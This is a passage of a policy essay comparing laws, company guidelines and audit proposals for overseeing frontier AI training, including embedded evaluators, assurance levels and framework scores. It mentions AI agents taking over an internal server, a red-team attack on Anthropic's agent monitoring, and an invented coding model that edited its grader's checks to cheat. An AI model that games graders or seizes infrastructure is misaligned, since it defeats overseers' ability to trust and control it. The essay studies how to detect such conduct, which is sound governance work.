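Someone else then writes a dissenting report, which looks for flaws in the argument and estimates the risk separately. The training team has to reply. The documents go to a group of senior leaders that includes the head of safety, the chief scientist and a head or vice-president of research, any of whom can veto the run. The leaders responsible for the run also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If someone later discovers a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security vulnerability, the company has to activate a plan for pausing every affected run.

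IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) describes OpenAI's proposed guidelines for training safety. After a serious incident, researchers would look for the cause by changing one part of the training or by sampling the model's behaviour again, and OpenAI would publish the conclusions. To address the risk that one model passes its faults to another, staff should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, including any data it wrote or answers it graded for other models.

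These guidelines come closer than any of the laws to providing the evidence that the training experiments suggest an assessor needs. They would have someone look for flawed rewards before the model learned from them, and would preserve the transcripts that investigators had to search after the July attacks. But much still depends on how staff interpret a warning. Automatically pausing a run when nobody acknowledges an alert would not have helped on 27 June, because staff looked into an alert about the hacking tests and let the run continue. The rule about problems that undermine the safety case might have helped in early July, when staff found that agents had taken over an internal server, but only if staff had recognised the takeover as such a problem.

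OpenAI's guidelines are a company commitment, not law. The company said in September that it was still putting them into practice and expected to change them. Auditors are supposed to get enough access to verify a safety case, but OpenAI can rewrite the guidelines. If it included them in the framework that California requires, it could be fined for breaking them.

### Evaluators inside the company

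An outsider who tests a model through a programming interface cannot see whether the developer follows guidelines like these. Charnock and colleagues, several of them at the research organisation GovAI, therefore propose embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators would work in the developer's offices with access similar to that of employees doing the same kind of work. They would see training environments, monitoring systems, agent logs and incident reports, and could interview staff. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

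Two trials took place in 2026. In the first, in March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. The second was the six-day investigation at OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face. The evaluators at OpenAI could not query the main model or access the infrastructure data directly, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The first trial is good evidence that an outsider can find faults in a company's safeguards, but neither tested whether an embedded evaluator could find hidden misalignment by reading training records.

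Charnock and colleagues want future assessments to run continuously and to cover both a model's alignment throughout its life and how internal agents are monitored and restricted. A developer that refused a request for information would have to give a reason. The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least quarterly, and serious unresolved problems would go to the company's board or a similar body. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI have committed their companies to hosting embedded evaluators, and Amodei has promised a continuing arrangement. The law does not require either company to keep these commitments.

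In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels to show outsiders how much such an assessment had established. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. The paper recommends the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Each conclusion would lapse when its conditions no longer held. For instance, an assessment of a model would not automatically remain valid after the developer retrained it. Even the highest level might leave a model's aims in doubt, because an honest company can misunderstand its own model.

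### Limits on further development

OpenAI made a different kind of proposal in late November. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary on ai-today.org, describes a company post calling for limits on how far future systems may exceed human abilities. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before going past each limit. OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. The trigger would therefore be mainly product-based, although developers could take the measurements during training.

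The first check would be on monitorability. Overseers who can see what a model is doing may catch misconduct even if they do not know whether it is aligned, which is an advantage over testing for good behaviour. But OpenAI has not yet proposed an exact limit or a way to pass the check. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limitations are poorly understood. As with other checks, the assessor would also need to know whether the developer had trained the model to pass.

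OpenAI argues that shared rules would solve the problem of a company falling behind its competitors if it pauses alone. In a separate policy statement, OpenAI says it will work with other leading developers on voluntary standards, with or without government support. Such standards could take effect sooner than a law, but a company under pressure could stop following them.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside frontier companies. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would go well beyond SB 53, because a regulator could refuse permission before the model was finished. The regulator would have to judge the planned training, and perhaps earlier models, because there would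 be no finished model to test.

The British government has taken a more cautious approach. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, finds that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, especially as risks now emerge during development. The institute plans to work with developers on better practices that could later inform formal standards, but does not seek to impose requirements. It also lacks the power to impose them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill.

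### Trigger, evidence and requirement compared

| Rule | Status | Trigger | Evidence | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law, with a voluntary code | Training compute, or designation by the Commission | Tests of the model and a description of its training | Assess and reduce risks, report incidents |
| California's SB 53 | Law | Training compute, with more duties above a revenue threshold | The developer's own framework and reports | Publish and follow the framework, report incidents |
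| New York's RAISE Act | Law, from January 2027 | Similar to California's | Similar to California's | Similar, with faster incident reports |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Law | Being a large frontier developer | The framework and an outside audit | Publish a framework and pay for a yearly audit |
| OpenAI's training guidelines | Company commitment | Starting or continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run | Data, graders, tasks, sandbox and monitoring | Answer a dissenting report and get leaders' approval |
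| Embedded assessments | Commitment by two companies, with details proposed by Charnock and colleagues | Being a frontier developer | Internal systems, staff and records | Give access and respond to findings |
| AI Assurance Levels | Proposal by Brundage and colleagues | Performance no more than a year behind the best | Tests and interviews at the lowest level, training records at higher ones | Undergo an audit at a stated level |
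| Shared capability limits | Proposal by OpenAI | Reaching an agreed level of capability | Monitorability first | Show adequate safeguards before continuing |
| Amodei's outline | Proposal for a law | Being a frontier company | Risk assessments, outside tests and embedded evaluators | Obey any block on training and wait between models |
| British best practice | Voluntary, still in development | None in law | Not yet settled | None in law |

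The laws with a process-based trigger do not require especially detailed evidence about that process. Model B, the invented coding model that learned to edit its grader's checks, illustrates how much each rule might reveal. Under SB 53, the developer might publish a framework and a report on B without mentioning the grader. The EU's documentation would probably reveal that an automatic grader existed, but not that B had cheated in 6% of its rewarded attempts halfway through training. Under OpenAI's guidelines, someone would look for the flaw in the grader before the run, and a reviewer who missed it might still see the cheating in the stored transcripts. An embedded evaluator could find the 6% figure and notice that it fell just after the developer began penalising detected edits. The check on monitorability would test whether overseers could see B cheating now, which would be useful even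 if nobody had found the flaw.

No law in the table clearly entitles an outside assessor to routinely see all of that evidence. The Commission's power to evaluate models may come closest, but the Commission would need to know what to request.

### What companies promise and what they do

Company frameworks are central to both SB 53 and the EU's Code, so their commitments matter. Stelling and colleagues, at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of twelve developers on 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. Most companies could have scored much higher by copying one another, since a framework that combined the best existing commitment on each criterion would have scored 54%.

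The study defines "assurance processes" as measures that provide positive evidence that a company will not lose control of its model. These were the weakest part of the companies' plans for reducing risk, with a median score of 6%. OpenAI scored highest, at 30%, but nine of the twelve scored 10% or less. Most described research they intended to do. Google DeepMind called its thresholds for misalignment exploratory and did not say how much misalignment risk it would accept. An audit that only checked compliance with such a framework would provide little assurance about hidden misalignment.

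Some frameworks also allow a company to relax its safeguards if a competitor has already released something equally dangerous. If every company did this, standards could fall step by step without anyone breaking a commitment. Repeatedly comparing each new model with the previous one can hide a gradual decline in a similar way.

Stelling and colleagues scored documents, not behaviour, so a careful company with a brief framework would have scored badly. Conversely, xAI scored points for committing to share its evaluation results, but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. The scores date from 2025, before OpenAI's training guidelines and a major revision of Anthropic's framework, so they are better evidence of what companies promise when left to themselves than of their current plans.

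Outside tests can also fail because nobody acts on the results. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. It classified 179 of the findings as showing a significant risk from a particular model or developer, and found no specific and proportionate public response from the company to 154 of these (86%). Governments took up 40 of a slightly broader set of 211 findings, but only one case led to binding action.

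This probably understates how often companies respond. A response counted only if the company announced a specific measure, such as a new safeguard, and publicly credited the finding, so a quiet fix counted as no response. Even so, quiet fixes are a problem for anyone relying on the evaluation, because outsiders cannot tell whether the fault was fixed.

Better evidence has limited value unless the rule also requires companies to respond to it. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies publish a plan for dealing with each assessment's recommendations and report on their progress. The Belfer Center's researchers recommend formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the fixes, like those that food, drug and transport regulators already have. Checking a fix for hidden misalignment would need tests that the developer had not trained the model on.

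### Objections to examining training

A company might comply on paper by producing a thick safety case while training its models much as before. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and argued that the company's main problem was its culture, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He thinks the rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

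A rule can make carelessness easier to see, even if it cannot make staff careful. A dissenting report gives someone the job of finding fault, and an embedded evaluator can compare the written procedure with what happens when an alert goes off. Brundage and colleagues also worry that audits could turn into box-ticking. They want auditors to choose their own measures instead of confirming those the company prefers, and they want a separate body to audit the auditors. These safeguards would help little if the company could overrule every objection without explanation.

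**Trade secrets.** Reward designs and training data are among a developer's most valuable secrets, and evaluators who work on site may learn more than they need to. Charnock and colleagues accept that this risk is greater on site than in remote testing. Their remedies include supervising the evaluators, limiting what they can take away, and making them wait before joining a competitor. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, or having an AI system summarise it. A summary of reward code could leave out a small flaw, so letting evaluators read the code on a company computer seems a better compromise. The developer would keep the only copy, and evaluators could still look for ways a model could cheat.

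A law that required particular training methods would soon be outdated, but SB 53 and OpenAI's guidelines let a company change its methods if it documents its reasons. This flexibility also lets a company lower its standards. Stelling and colleagues found several frameworks whose commitments had become weaker or vaguer without a clear justification. A law could let developers choose their methods but require them to publish and explain each change to their frameworks, so that outsiders could see whether it was an improvement.

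**Auditors may depend on the companies they audit.** An auditor selected and paid by a developer has a reason not to upset it. The developer can also control the auditor's access and the publication of its findings. None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined included a promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts to stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors, and research into other ways of paying for audits. Charnock and colleagues would let a developer remove sensitive details from a report, but the evaluators would keep control of the text and state whether any removal affected their conclusions.

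Independent auditors still rely on employees who are willing to talk to them. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, wrote that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak and could weaken outside accountability. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. The letter gives only one side of the dispute, but the danger it describes exists whoever was right. Legal protection for staff who answer an auditor's questions would reduce that danger.

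**An advantage for large companies.** Safety work costs money that a new company may not have. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that monitoring adds 20% to the computing power OpenAI uses in development, and argues that this will make it harder for others to build frontier models. But smaller training runs need less monitoring, so this cost is less of a barrier than a fixed fee. Fixed costs also look manageable at this scale. A company just above California's revenue threshold would spend about 0.2% of its revenue on a second-level audit costing $1 million, the low end of Brundage and colleagues' estimate. By contrast, getting a modified crop approved can cost more than a small breeder could earn from the crop.

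California's revenue threshold exempts small companies from the heaviest duties, but the largest developers could still gain an advantage by writing the standards. If voluntary rules required the monitoring tools that two or three companies already used, a competitor with an equally safe method might fail the check. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the government final approval of auditing standards. This would reduce the companies' control if the government had enough expertise of its own.
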